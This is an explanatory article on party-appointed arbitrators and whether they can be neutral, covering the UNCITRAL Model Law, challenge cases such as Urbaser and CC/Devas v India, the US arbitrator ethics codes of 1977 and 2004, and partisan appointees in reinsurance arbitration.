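# Party-appointed arbitrators and whether a decision-maker chosen by one side can be neutral

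## How three-member tribunals are chosen and what neutrality requires

Arbitration is a private way of deciding legal disputes. Instead of going to court, the parties agree to put their case to one or more arbitrators of their own choosing and to accept the outcome as binding. The arbitrators form a tribunal, and courts can enforce its decision, called the award. The parties usually agree to arbitrate in a contract clause, signed before any dispute arises. Companies arbitrate over construction, insurance or the carriage of goods. Foreign investors arbitrate against governments under investment treaties, in which two states promise certain protections to each other's investors. Catherine Rogers (2023) writes in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* that a main reason arbitration is popular for cross-border disputes is that neither side wants to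 plead in the other's national courts.

International cases commonly go to a three-member tribunal. Each side names one arbitrator, and a third presides. Most legal systems require the party-appointed arbitrators to judge impartially between the two sides, but arbitration lawyers disagree sharply over whether such arbitrators can be impartial.

### Making a tribunal

Many countries share rules that come from the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted in 1985 for legislatures to copy and amended in 2006 (UNCITRAL, 2008). UNCITRAL currently counts 93 states with legislation based on the Model Law or influenced by it, though each may depart from the text.

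Under the Model Law, the parties may choose the number of arbitrators, and the default is three. Each party appoints one, and the two appointees choose the presiding arbitrator. A party cannot block the case by refusing to appoint someone, because thirty days after a request the other side may ask a court, or another authority designated by the country, to make the appointment. The court or authority may also be asked to appoint the presiding arbitrator if the two appointees cannot agree on one within thirty days. It must look for someone independent and impartial, and for the presiding arbitrator it must also consider the advantage of choosing someone who shares neither party's nationality. Its choice cannot be appealed.

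An arbitral institution, which administers arbitrations under its own rules, often fills such gaps. According to Rogers, institutions make appointments in only about 25% of cases, mostly because a party has defaulted or the two sides could not agree on a presiding or sole arbitrator. Otherwise the parties choose, and in most countries they may choose almost anyone without an improper conflict of interest, including non-lawyers and people who have never sat as arbitrators.

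A case is decided by two votes out of three, so an arbitrator who always sides with the party that appointed them still needs the vote of either the presiding arbitrator or the other party's appointee.

The losing party then has very little recourse. Under article 34 of the Model Law, a court may set an award aside if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if a party had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, if the tribunal went beyond what the parties had submitted to it, or if the tribunal's composition or procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. It may also do so if the law does not allow such a dispute to be arbitrated, or if the award conflicts with public policy. It may not do so for an ordinary mistake, so the award stands even if two arbitrators misread the contract or believe the wrong witness. An appeal court can review a biased trial judge's reasoning,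 so neutrality matters considerably more in an arbitrator.

### Where the practice came from

States named their own arbitrators long before model laws existed. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Great Britain put claims arising out of the War of Independence before five commissioners. The king named two, the president named two with the Senate's consent, and those four had to choose the fifth unanimously. If they could not agree, each pair proposed a name and the commissioners drew lots between the two.

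The Treaty of Washington of 1871 dealt with a more dangerous dispute. The United States alleged that Britain had broken its neutrality in the American Civil War by supplying warships to the Confederacy, including the CSS *Alabama*. The United States and Britain each appointed one of the tribunal's five members, and the tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. The arbitration lawyer V. V. Veeder, whom Rogers quotes, believed that without the right to appoint there would have been no treaty and no award. His claim can't be tested, but it makes sense as bargaining, because a state that submits to arbitration gives up a sovereign power of decision, and having some say over who decides makes that easier to accept.

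The Hague Convention of 1899, which established the Permanent Court of Arbitration, kept the practice. It continues at the International Court of Justice, where a state with no national on the bench may name a judge ad hoc. It also continues under the 1965 convention that created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which administers claims by investors against states.

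According to Rogers, party appointment was originally meant to prevent bias. If each side could name someone of its own nationality, neither side's nationality or legal culture would dominate the tribunal or be missing from it. This argument supports balance across the panel, which is possible even if two members lean in opposite directions. Modern rules also require each member to be neutral, and the argument for balance does not show that each member can be.

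The nationality rationale has weakened as well. *Urbaser et al. v. The Argentine Republic* (Bucher and Martinez-Fraga, 2010) recounts how one ICSID tribunal was formed. Urbaser and a Bilbao water consortium filed a claim against Argentina in July 2007 under a treaty between Argentina and Spain. The claimants named a Spaniard and Argentina named an Argentine, but under the ICSID Convention neither could sit unless both sides agreed, and they did not. The claimants later chose an American, Pedro Martinez-Fraga, and Argentina chose a Briton, Ian Brownlie. Each side also rejected the other's candidates for president, and one or both refused each of the three people ICSID proposed between May and July 2009. In October 2009, the chairman of ICSID's governing council appointed a Swiss professor, Andreas Bucher, to preside. Brownlie died the following January, and Argentina replaced him with Campbell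 McLachlan, a professor from New Zealand. In the resulting tribunal, neither party's arbitrator shared its nationality.

### Independence, impartiality and predisposition

People use "neutral" loosely for several conditions. Independence means having no financial, professional or personal ties to a party that could sway the decision. Impartiality is a state of mind in which the arbitrator favors neither party. A predisposition is a view on a legal question or a type of case that the arbitrator held before hearing the dispute.

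Suppose a shipyard and a shipping line disagree over a clause that excuses late delivery in bad weather, and there are three candidates for arbitrator. Adams owns a large block of shares in the shipyard. She is scrupulous and may well judge the case fairly, or even lean against the yard to avoid seeming biased, but she is not independent, whether or not she is impartial. Brandt has never worked for or invested in either company, but he is convinced that the yard's managers are crooks. He is independent but not impartial. Costa has no ties to anyone involved and no feelings about them, but some years ago she published an article arguing that such clauses excuse a builder only when the weather made work impossible. If the yard needs a broader reading, she will probably vote against it.

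One way to tell Brandt from Costa is to imagine that the companies changed places, so that the line's managers ran the yard, while the arguments stayed the same. Brandt's vote might change, but Costa's would not, because she would reject the wide reading from any builder.

Not everyone accepts these divisions. In *Urbaser* the claimants treated independence as an outward fact about relationships and impartiality as a state of mind. Bucher and Martinez-Fraga thought attempts to separate the two could not escape "their inherent redundancy," because an arbitrator who lacks independent judgment ends up favoring somebody, and the reverse is also true. They also relied on the text of the ICSID Convention, which refers to independent judgment in English and impartiality in Spanish, with both versions authentic. Merging the two ideas does little harm when the question is whether to remove a particular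 arbitrator. It is less helpful for finding out why appointees vote as they do, since a share portfolio, a grudge and a published article call for different remedies.

Their definition of what the law can reasonably demand is more useful. They observed that no adult is absolutely independent and impartial. Under their definition, an arbitrator must be able to weigh the merits of a case without relying on irrelevant factors.

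### Justifiable doubts

Under article 12 of the Model Law, a party may challenge an arbitrator if circumstances give rise to "justifiable doubts as to his impartiality or independence". Anyone whom a party approaches about an appointment must disclose such circumstances, and the duty lasts until the case ends. UNCITRAL (2021) uses the same test in its Arbitration Rules, which are separate from the Model Law and which parties can adopt for their own case. Trans-Lex's *Grounds for challenge of an arbitrator* (2016), an entry in a University of Cologne collection of commercial law principles, applies the test from the viewpoint of a reasonable third person who knows the relevant facts. The challenger need not prove actual bias.

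The same test applies to all three members of the tribunal, although the United States long made an exception for party-appointed arbitrators who openly favored their side. A challenger has to point to something more than the appointment itself, because the right to appoint in article 11 would be worthless if the appointment alone were a ground for doubt.

Adams's shares would be enough for disqualification, and so would Brandt's opinion of the managers, if anyone could prove he held it. Costa's case is harder, and two well-known rulings on arbitrators like her reached different results.

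In *Urbaser* the claimants challenged McLachlan, Argentina's appointee, over two of his publications. In the more pointed passage, from a 2007 book, he called the decision in *Maffezini v Spain* "heretical." The tribunal in that case had let an investor use a most-favored-nation clause to borrow an easier route to arbitration from a different treaty. Under such a clause, a state promises investors from its treaty partner terms as good as those it gives to investors from elsewhere. Urbaser relied on the same treaty that was at issue in *Maffezini*. The other publication was an article about the defense of necessity, which Argentina had raised in several cases to justify its emergency measures during an economic crisis. In it he wrote that the views of a committee that found errors in one award against Argentina, *CMS*, deserved great weight.

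Under ICSID's rules, the other two members of a tribunal decide a challenge to an arbitrator, and Bucher and Martinez-Fraga rejected the one against McLachlan. They ruled that holding an opinion on a relevant legal question was not enough to disqualify him. The challenger had to connect the opinion to support for a party, to the arbitrator's own interest in the outcome, or to a relationship with someone else in the case. They added that an earlier opinion must not be so strong that it stops the arbitrator from taking full account of the facts and arguments. They believed McLachlan's assurance to the parties that he would approach the case without having prejudged anything.

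Much of the two arbitrators' reasoning was that if published views disqualified people, nearly every arbitrator who had written about investment law would be open to challenge, and the system would stop working. That is a good reason to tolerate predispositions, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The two arbitrators conceded that a scholar's opinion may influence how he later decides the same issue. Martinez-Fraga, one of the two, was the claimants' own appointee and voted against their challenge, though arbitrators as a profession had something to lose if it succeeded.

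*CC/Devas v India* arose from a 2005 contract in which Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, licensed satellite spectrum to Devas. Antrix terminated the contract in 2011 after a cabinet committee cited essential security interests, and Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a treaty claim. The shareholders appointed Francisco Orrego Vicuña, India appointed Anil Dev Singh, and those two chose Marc Lalonde to preside. India then challenged Orrego Vicuña and Lalonde on the ground of issue conflict, meaning a settled view on a legal question that the tribunal would have to answer. The question was how to read a treaty exception for essential security interests.

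Peter Tomka, the president of the International Court of Justice, decided the challenges under the justifiable-doubts test. In *Decision on the Respondent's Challenge to the Hon. Marc Lalonde* (2013), he agreed that a prior view is not enough to disqualify an arbitrator. There must be an appearance of prejudgment on an issue where the parties could reasonably expect an open mind. Orrego Vicuña had presided over the tribunals in *CMS*, *Sempra* and *Enron*, which all read a similar exception narrowly against Argentina. After review committees criticized the reasoning in all three cases, he defended his position in a 2011 chapter. Tomka removed him, doubting that a reasonable observer would think India had any chance of changing Orrego Vicuña's mind. Lalonde had sat in two of the same cases and joined the same conclusions, but he stayed because he had taken no position since the committees'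 decisions. The claimants won without their first appointee when the tribunal found India liable for unlawful expropriation, as IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) reports.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. ICSID's convention sets a higher bar for disqualification, a "manifest" lack of the required qualities, and McLachlan's record consisted of some passages of scholarship, while Orrego Vicuña's included three awards and a published defense of them. Neither result depended on which legal view was right. The two men disagreed about necessity, and McLachlan had endorsed a committee that criticized a tribunal over which Orrego Vicuña had presided. The difference in how *Devas* treated Orrego Vicuña and Lalonde is uncomfortable because it arose partly from Orrego Vicuña having continued to write. An arbitrator who wants to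 keep getting cases might conclude that it is safer to keep strong views private, and the other side would then never learn of them.

### How appointment could produce favor

Challenges identify individual arbitrators with something damaging on the record, but they don't settle the wider suspicion that arbitrators tend to favor the side that appointed them even when their records contain nothing objectionable. Appointment could produce this favor in several ways, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

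Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a post about a research project with the political scientist Anton Strezhnev, distinguishes a selection effect from an affiliation effect. The selection effect arises because a party can search for the candidate most inclined to its view of the case. The affiliation effect arises because an arbitrator who knows which party appointed them may lean toward that party, perhaps without noticing and despite trying to stay neutral.

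Party-appointed arbitrators can vote consistently for the side that appointed them simply because each side selects people who already share its view of the law. Suppose half of all arbitrators read a disputed treaty clause in the investor's favor and half in the state's, and each votes on that reading no matter who made the appointment. If both sides research the candidates, investors will appoint only from the first half and states only from the second. Every appointee will then vote for the appointing party on that clause while applying an honest view of the law. If appointments were made by lot, about half would vote that way. A lopsided tally of votes therefore cannot establish loyalty. To detect selection, a researcher would compare appointees' votes with what they wrote before anyone appointed them, or with their votes in cases where they presided or the opposite side appointed them.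 If their votes stay the same whoever made the appointment, selection is the better explanation. However, the people with the clearest views are the least likely to get appointments from both sides.

The affiliation effect is the claim that an arbitrator would have voted the other way in the same case if the other party had appointed them. Court and tribunal records can't show this directly because each case happens only once. Researchers can come close with an experiment in which they give arbitrators an identical dispute and randomly vary what each is told about who appointed them. Random assignment spreads the arbitrators' prior views evenly between the groups, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from what they were told.

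Blind appointment, in which arbitrators do not learn which party chose them, targets the affiliation effect but does not stop parties from choosing arbitrators who already lean toward their position. Even the affiliation effect may soon return. Florence Jaeger, a reader who commented on the Wolters Kluwer post, pointed out that arbitrators can probably guess who appointed them once the argument starts. An arbitrator known for reading treaties in favor of investors can infer that the investor made the appointment.

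The reappointment incentive arises because arbitrators generally earn fees case by case, and someone who pleases an appointing party, or the law firm advising it, may hope for more work. Critics of unilateral appointment emphasize this incentive. Rogers cites Albert Jan van den Berg, an arbitrator himself, who warned that arbitrators may become dependent in some way on the parties that appoint them. The incentive weakens independence, in the sense used above, and could distort the judgment even of an arbitrator with no fondness for the party and no settled view of the law.

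To test whether the hope of reappointment affects how arbitrators vote, a study could compare arbitrators who need the next appointment with those who do not, such as those close to retirement. It could also compare the same arbitrators before and after a change in how they earn their living. Showing that arbitrators who vote for investors later receive more appointments from investors would not be enough, because investors who simply chose arbitrators for their legal views would produce the same pattern. The incentive also need not always favor the appointing party. The two party-appointed arbitrators often choose who presides, so an arbitrator who hopes to preside in future cases has a reason not to look like any party's advocate.

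## Rules on partisan arbitrators in the United States and the reversal of 2004

American lawyers once mostly assumed that party-appointed arbitrators in domestic cases could not be neutral, and they wrote that assumption into their rules. Until 2004, the main ethics code for commercial arbitrators in the United States treated party-appointed arbitrators as partisans unless something showed otherwise. The code's sponsors then reversed the presumption. The old rules, the new ones and the argument between their supporters are good evidence of how neutral the profession thought a party-appointed arbitrator could be.

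### The older practice

Americans had not always expected party-appointed arbitrators to be partisan. Byrne (2003) recounts in *A New Code of Ethics for Commercial Arbitrators* that George Washington's will left any dispute over his estate to "three impartial and intelligent men," one chosen by each disputant and the third by those two. Nineteenth-century judges disagreed about whether an arbitrator was an agent. In 1844 a judge in Tennessee insisted that an arbitrator was not the agent of whoever selected him and owed equal justice to both sides. Chief Justice Gibson of Pennsylvania thought that an arbitrator's power came from agency, because the parties had authorized him to act.

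By the middle of the twentieth century, many lawyers assumed that the two party appointees on a three-member tribunal would be partisans. In his 1961 dissent in *In re the Arbitration between Astoria Medical Group & Health Insurance Plan*, Breitel cited a survey estimating that such tribunals heard half of all grievance arbitrations under union contracts and a tenth of commercial arbitrations. He also quoted a commentator who believed that appellate judges must have known from their own years in practice that this way of choosing arbitrators made impartiality "an impossible ideal." Breitel conceded that most specialists preferred wholly impartial tribunals. They tolerated partisan appointees because they thought the method of appointment produced them.

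### *Astoria*

Breitel was writing about a dispute over doctors' pay that reached New York's highest court the following year. The Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York (HIP), a nonprofit insurer, contracted with partnerships of physicians to treat its policyholders. It paid each partnership a fixed sum per patient and promised a supplement, under criteria the two sides would agree on later. If they couldn't agree, three arbitrators would set the criteria. HIP would appoint one, the physicians another, and those two would choose the third.

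They couldn't agree, so the physicians appointed a lawyer, Samuel Seligsohn, and HIP appointed George Baehr, a distinguished doctor who had helped to incorporate HIP and been its president from 1950 to 1957. Baehr still sat on HIP's board and was a paid consultant to it, which made him much less independent than a shareholder would have been. Before any hearing, the physicians asked the courts to remove him, and two lower courts sided with them. In March 1962 the Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three.

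Writing for the majority in *Mtr. of Astoria Med. Group (Health Ins.)*, Fuld (1962) treated the dispute as a matter of contract. He reasoned that people who agree to a familiar kind of tribunal also accept its customs. Experience with three-member tribunals, he wrote, had made it commonly accepted that party-appointed arbitrators "are not and cannot be 'neutral'" in the way that the third arbitrator or a judge is. HIP and the physicians could have required disinterested appointees but had not. He added that the right to appoint would mean little if parties could use it only to choose a neutral, and that they bargain for it and litigate over it because it lets them choose someone sympathetic.

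That last argument is weaker than it looks. Fuld also praised party appointees for their specialized knowledge, which can help a third arbitrator who does not know the field. A party might well value the right to choose an expert even if the expert had to be impartial.

The majority did set limits. A party could not appoint itself. Every arbitrator had to take an oath to hear the case fairly and make a just award, unless the parties waived it, and a court could set aside an award if a party's arbitrator broke the oath. "Partisan he may be, but not dishonest," Fuld wrote. A party challenging an award would need to show overt misconduct, because an arbitrator's relationship with the appointing party or interest in the subject was not enough. Fuld left it unclear how far an arbitrator could favor the appointing party without breaking the oath. He stressed that the court was enforcing this arrangement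 because the parties had chosen it, whether or not it was desirable.

Chief Judge Desmond dissented on the narrow ground that Baehr would be judging his own cause, since as a director he had taken part in the decision now in dispute. If a director could sit in his own corporation's case, Desmond argued, an individual might as well appoint himself. He did not ask the court to ban appointees whose ties would probably incline them toward one side, and he said the appeal did not raise that question. So none of the seven judges ruled out an arbitrator who was merely sympathetic to the appointing party.

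The legislature took a similar approach. Six days after the decision, the governor signed a bill under which an award could be vacated for partiality only if the partial arbitrator had been "appointed as a neutral." An advisory committee had recommended the change in 1958, also on the ground that nobody expected a party's own arbitrator to be neutral.

### The 1977 Code

A national code of ethics came later, and it began with a complaint about a conflict of interest. During an arbitration in about 1971, a prominent lawyer's client discovered that the other side had hired the arbitrator's law firm for a separate matter. According to Byrne, the lawyer asked Howard Holtzmann, who chaired the executive committee of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), for a copy of the code of ethics, and Holtzmann had to tell him that there wasn't one.

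The AAA and the American Bar Association (ABA) each appointed a five-member committee, with Holtzmann as chairman. The drafters sent a questionnaire to 39,000 people and received more than 12,000 replies, about 7,000 of them from people who had recently served as arbitrators. They also held two public hearings and circulated 51,000 copies of a draft. Holtzmann told Byrne they wanted the code to reflect real practice and what practitioners considered ethical, rather than theorists' opinions. Their work is therefore better evidence of professional opinion than a single judge's account of custom, although people who answer a questionnaire about ethics may not describe their conduct accurately.

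The result was *The Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (1977). Its sponsors wrote that they would prefer parties to agree on the same ethical standards for every arbitrator. But they recognized that the long-established practice was different, and Canon VII made partisanship the default. The two party-appointed arbitrators counted as "nonneutrals" unless both parties told them that all three arbitrators were to be neutral, or the contract, the arbitration rules or the governing law required neutrality. The drafters warned that foreign law might require it.

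Canon VII released non-neutral arbitrators from several duties:

- They could be predisposed toward the appointing party, including toward deciding in its favor.
- They could form business or personal relationships during the case that a neutral arbitrator had to avoid.
- They had to disclose their interests and relationships only in general terms, and they did not have to withdraw when the opposing party objected.
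- They could discuss any aspect of the case with the appointing party, as long as they first announced that they intended to. One announcement covered every later conversation.
- They could arrange their pay with the appointing party without following the safeguards for other arbitrators.

Partisan arbitrators still had to act in good faith. They could not use delaying tactics, harass witnesses or knowingly mislead the other arbitrators, and they had to keep the tribunal's deliberations secret. The idea was that an arbitrator could want one side to win and still be honest in trying to help it.

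Courts generally accepted this, though some were uneasy about arbitrators' financial arrangements with the parties that appointed them. *Annotations to the Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes*, later produced by the ABA and the College of Commercial Arbitrators, a professional society, collects the relevant rulings. In *Barcon* (1981), New Jersey's highest court objected to a non-neutral arbitrator who did substantial business with the appointing party and received payments from it during the arbitration. In *Grabbert* (1991), a Rhode Island court ruled that a non-neutral arbitrator could not work for a contingent fee, one that depends on the outcome, although it found no causal link between the fee and the tribunal's unanimous award. But in *Sunkist* (1993), a federal appeals court treated party appointees' partiality as common and consistent with the ethical rules of the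 time. As late as 2002, in another federal appeal quoted by Byrne, Judge Easterbrook wrote that parties could agree to use "interested (even beholden) arbitrators".

### How the presumption changed

The revision that ended this default began with an unrelated rule, the 1977 Code's ban on arbitrators soliciting appointments. Robert Holtzman, a California lawyer (not Judge Holtzmann), noticed the ban after the AAA asked him to give promotional lectures about arbitration. An ABA committee worked on advertising and disclosure from 1995 to 1999 and expected its draft to pass easily.

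The ABA's international lawyers objected because international arbitration required every member of a tribunal to be neutral, and commercial disputes increasingly crossed borders. The 1977 Code also gave no guidance to party-appointed arbitrators who were supposed to serve as neutrals. The ABA set up a new task force, which reconsidered the role of party appointees from the beginning. Holtzman (2009), who had been on the task force, later called their treatment the new code's "most radical departure" from earlier versions in *The Role of Arbitrator Ethics*. According to Byrne, the drafters were mainly under pressure to match international practice and did not start from any finding that American appointees had become less partisan.

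*The Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (2004), published by the AAA, took effect on March 1 of that year. It presumes that all three arbitrators are neutral and holds the party appointees to the same standards as the third, unless the parties' agreement, the arbitration rules they have adopted, or the applicable law provides otherwise. The sponsors said that neutrality is generally essential in cases with international aspects, but they accepted that parties to some domestic cases might prefer partisan arbitrators.

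Under Canon IX, party-appointed arbitrators must find out as early as possible, and no later than the tribunal's first meeting with the parties, whether the parties want them to be neutral or non-neutral. They read the contract, the rules and the law, and may also ask about unwritten understandings, such as those based on the parties' past dealings or a well-known custom of their trade. They report their conclusion to the parties and the other arbitrators. If they conclude that the parties wanted non-neutrals, they may act as non-neutrals unless the parties, the institution or the tribunal decides differently. While they are unsure, they must behave as neutrals.

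Suppose a shipyard and a shipping line have a contract that calls for three arbitrators without specifying whether they must be neutral. In 1980 the two appointees would have been free to favor the companies that chose them. Today they must be impartial unless they find, for example, that companies in their trade customarily appoint partisans. It is a little odd that the appointees themselves are the first to decide whether they may be partisan. Fuld's reasoning about custom survives in Canon IX, but custom must now overcome a presumption of neutrality.

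Canon X contains the special rules for non-neutrals, whom the drafters called "Canon X arbitrators." The main differences are these:

| | Neutral party-appointed arbitrator | Canon X arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Must be impartial and independent. May hold views on general issues, but may not have prejudged the specific questions in the case. | May be predisposed toward the appointing party and toward deciding for it, but must otherwise act with good faith, integrity and fairness. |
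| Disclosure | Must disclose relevant interests and relationships to all parties and to the other arbitrators. Should usually withdraw if one party alleges partiality, unless a challenge procedure applies or the objection is insubstantial. | Must make the same disclosures, but need not withdraw when only the opposing party asks. |
| Contact with the appointing party | May discuss a few subjects, such as suitability for the appointment, the choice of the third arbitrator, pay and scheduling, but not the merits. | May discuss almost any aspect of the case after announcing the intention to do so. May not reveal deliberations or decisions, or discuss an issue once the tribunal has it under consideration. |

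Canon X is stricter than the old Canon VII in some respects. Non-neutral arbitrators now owe full disclosure, so that everyone can judge how partisan they are. They may discuss the issues with the neutral third arbitrator only when the other party's appointee is present, unless the parties and arbitrators agree otherwise. If they write to the third arbitrator, they must send a copy to the other appointee. These rules make it harder for a partisan to lobby the third arbitrator in private, but they do not stop a partisan from arguing for the appointing party when all three deliberate.

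For neutral arbitrators, the line between general views and prejudgment is harder to draw than the drafters' wording implies. Costa's article on bad-weather clauses expressed a general view, but it comes very close to answering the question in a dispute over such a clause.

### The drafters' debate

Byrne wrote her note as a law student in 2003, before the revision was final, and interviewed people on both sides. The most determined opponent of partisan appointees was the Center for Public Resources Institute for Dispute Resolution (CPR), which publishes its own arbitration rules. It convened a commission of more than fifty arbitration experts, who concluded that every arbitrator should act as a neutral. They complained that non-neutrals damaged arbitration's reputation and used improper pressure, such as by arriving late, dragging out the choice of a third arbitrator or threatening to resign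 over an unsatisfactory award. One commissioner who had presided over tribunals with non-neutrals swore never to do so again. He felt he had been made to conduct two arbitrations, one in the hearing room and another in the deliberations.

Defenders of the old practice appealed to freedom of contract and saw no reason for an outsider to object if two businesses knowingly agreed that each would have a partisan on the tribunal. They added that a partisan appointee hears the third arbitrator's first impressions in private and can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the outcome. In their view, a client who trusts that appointee may also accept a loss more readily, or agree to settle after the appointee explains which concessions are needed. They also argued that partisanship has a limit, because an arbitrator who ignores the facts soon loses the third arbitrator's respect and, with it,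 any chance of the vote needed for a majority.

Much of this defense came from lawyers in reinsurance, one of the fields that kept partisan appointees. Three of the practitioners Byrne cited were partners in the same law firm, and she interviewed all three on the same day. They knew the practice firsthand, but their agreement doesn't show that the whole profession shared their opinion.

One of them told her about an arbitrator his side had appointed who disliked acting as a partisan. The man knew the industry, soon saw the weaknesses in his appointing party's case, and drew testimony that harmed it. The lawyer gave this as a reason to prefer a shrewd non-neutral. This is only an anecdote from someone with a stake in the matter, but in it a party-appointed arbitrator followed the evidence against the party that chose him, which might lead a lawyer to choose someone else next time.

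The two sides also disagreed about whether the neutrality the new code demanded was attainable. Judge Clifford, dissenting in *Barcon*, thought that recognizing the partisanship of party appointees was "the only intellectually honest approach." If he was right, a presumption of neutrality could do harm, because the third arbitrator might stop discounting the arguments of colleagues who were still partisans. Craig, Park and Paulsson replied in a leading treatise on international arbitration that independence was "not illusory". By this they meant a professional attitude that stops arbitrators from sacrificing their convictions and reputation to please whoever appointed them. But concern for reputation discourages partisanship only if the people who appoint arbitrators value impartiality, and the lawyer in Byrne's anecdote did not.

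Howard Holtzmann, who had led the work on the 1977 Code, worried that some parties who arbitrate without an institution might keep using partisans out of habit, unaware that the presumption had changed. The loser could then challenge the award in court over the appointees' status, and the extra litigation would make arbitration less certain whichever way the judge ruled. Byrne concluded that the higher standard could do no harm as long as parties could still opt for partisans, but she wanted the AAA and the ABA to educate people about it first.

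### After 2004

The AAA also changed its commercial rules to require party-appointed arbitrators to be impartial and independent, unless the parties have agreed that they will be non-neutral. Because parties adopt an institution's rules by contract, the new presumption has a stronger basis in those rules than in an ethics code.

Some courts have adopted the presumption too. In *Borst v. Allstate* (2006), according to the American Bar Association/College of Commercial Arbitrators, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that party-appointed arbitrators are presumed impartial unless the contract or the applicable rules provide otherwise. One arbitrator had a substantial, continuing attorney-client relationship with the party that selected him. The court held that he was evidently partial as a matter of law and that full disclosure at the start could not cure this, so the award had to be vacated.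 In 1962, New York's highest court had let Baehr sit even though his ties to HIP were at least as close. In a 2011 federal case, *H&R Block v. Wild*, the two party appointees served as neutrals because of the presumption in the revised code.

Still, the code is not law. Judge Posner had said so of the 1977 version, and a federal appeals court relied on that point in *Delta Mine* (2001). As Holtzman describes the case, one party's arbitrator announced that he would stay in touch with that party and act as its advocate, and then did so. The trial court vacated the award because his conduct was inconsistent with the code. The appeals court reversed because a court may vacate an award only on the grounds in the federal arbitration statute, and the objecting party had not shown that the arbitrator's conduct misled his colleagues or prejudiced the outcome.

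Holtzman called arbitrators' ethics codes "wholly aspirational" and noted that they generally carry no sanctions. The AAA can stop giving new cases to arbitrators on its lists when somebody challenges their awards in court for inadequate disclosure. That may encourage arbitrators to disclose their relationships, but it does nothing about one who discloses everything and then always gives one side's witnesses the benefit of the doubt.

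In 1977 the code's sponsors wrote that few cases of unethical behavior by commercial arbitrators had arisen, and they repeated the sentence in 2004. Both statements have to be read against the ethical standard of the time. Favoring the appointing party was usually not unethical under the 1977 code, and although it usually is under the 2004 code, it seldom leaves evidence that an opponent could take to court. A low number of reported cases is therefore consistent with either a great deal of favoritism or very little.

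The profession's expectations of party-appointed arbitrators, as recorded in the two codes, changed on a fixed date, but parties went on choosing them in the same way. An arbitrator appointed in April 2004 under an ordinary domestic clause had a duty of impartiality that one appointed that February did not, though in both cases one side had made the choice alone and hoped to win. The codes do not show whether the new duty changed how arbitrators voted, which would require evidence from awards and deliberations.

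## Reinsurance, labor and health-plan arbitration, where open partisanship survives

The 2004 code lets parties opt for partisan arbitrators, and in some fields they still do. Reinsurers and the insurers they cover appoint people who may favor their side. Unions and employers put their own officials on arbitration boards. Patients with a claim against Kaiser Permanente, a large American health plan, can name a "party arbitrator" to sit beside Kaiser's. A neutral third member has the deciding vote when the other two disagree. Since nobody in these fields claims that the two appointees are neutral, the argument is over what the parties gain and lose by having them.

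### Reinsurance panels

A reinsurer takes on part of another insurer's risk under a contract called a treaty. The arbitration firm FedArb (2019) reports that it had never seen a treaty without an arbitration clause. *Party-Appointed Arbitrators on the Precipice* (Schiffer, 2021) describes the typical older clause, which requires all three arbitrators to be active or retired officers of insurance or reinsurance companies and to be "disinterested" in the outcome. The clause does not mention impartiality, though everyone agrees that the presiding arbitrator, called the umpire, must be neutral.

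Some treaties also contain an "honorable engagement" clause. Under the version reproduced by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017), the arbitrators need not follow strict rules of law or evidence and should apply industry custom and practice. A retired underwriter knows that custom better than most judges, but, as in *Astoria*, expertise alone doesn't explain why two of the arbitrators should be partisan.

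Partisan arbitrators are also useful in the private deliberations. An article in CCBJ, a magazine for corporate lawyers, advises parties to jealously guard their right to appoint, because a "knowledgeable and sympathetic arbitrator" may sway the panel. Partisans can also help to settle a case. ARIAS·U.S. (2025), the reinsurance arbitration society, reports in its quarterly that some presiding arbitrators have suggested that the two party appointees mediate together, if the parties agree. The presiding arbitrator takes no part in the mediation, and if it fails, all three decide the case on the evidence.

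Partisanship becomes awkward when a party misses the deadline for naming its arbitrator and the opponent names both. Maas (2015) asks what duties an arbitrator chosen this way owes to the defaulting party, and whether she may discuss the case with the party that selected her. If the industry expected arbitrators to be neutral, the first question would be easy, because she would owe both companies the same duties.

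### What the industry's code allows

ARIAS·U.S. certifies arbitrators and publishes rules and a code of conduct, but it does not administer cases as the AAA does. Its code is meant for every insurance and reinsurance arbitrator in the United States, certified or not. Courts consult the code but are not bound by it.

The society's original guidelines, which Schiffer quotes, allowed party-appointed arbitrators to be "initially predisposed" toward the appointing party's position unless the contract forbade it. They were to avoid a final judgment until both sides had presented their cases and the panel had fully deliberated, and were not to let the appointment influence their decision on any matter. The 2017 version of the code still allowed arbitrators to be predisposed, as Kei Kajiwara notes in NYU Law's *Second Circuit’s Old-Fashioned Approach to Evident Partiality of Party-Appointed Arbitrator*.

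Together, these provisions allow a selection effect but forbid an affiliation effect. An insurer may appoint someone who already shares its reading of the treaty, but that person should vote as they would have if the reinsurer had appointed them. This standard is nearly impossible to enforce in a single case, and it is stricter than Canon X of the 2004 code, which lets a non-neutral arbitrator favor the appointing party itself.

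Practice has moved far from the text. Schiffer, who sits as a reinsurance arbitrator, thinks that over 25 years the profession has stretched predisposition "to its breaking point." Some arbitrators believe they have a solemn duty to advocate for the appointing party, which includes questioning the other side's witnesses aggressively. Others believe they must rule for that party whatever the evidence. He considers these arbitrators a minority but gives no count. When ARIAS·U.S. surveyed its members in April 2024, the main ethical problems they named included conflicts of interest, forbidden ex parte contact, name-calling, and excluding a party's arbitrator from deliberations.

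The requirement that a party-appointed arbitrator be "disinterested" is fairly weak. Under the society's practical guide, it means that the arbitrator has no financial interest in the outcome and is not under a party's control, and arbitrators' fees do not count as payment that creates control. A federal judge cited that exemption in *National Indemnity v. IRB Brasil* (2016) when refusing to vacate an award that had been challenged because the presiding arbitrator had earlier served as party appointee for an affiliate of one side. Crowell & Moring's *Seventh Circuit Permits Reinsurance Arbitration To Proceed* reports that in 2011 a federal appeals court accepted as disinterested an arbitrator whom the insurer John Hancock had appointed in an earlier arbitration against the same opponent. An arbitrator can therefore hope for further appointments, and even make a living from them, and still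 be disinterested by the industry's definition.

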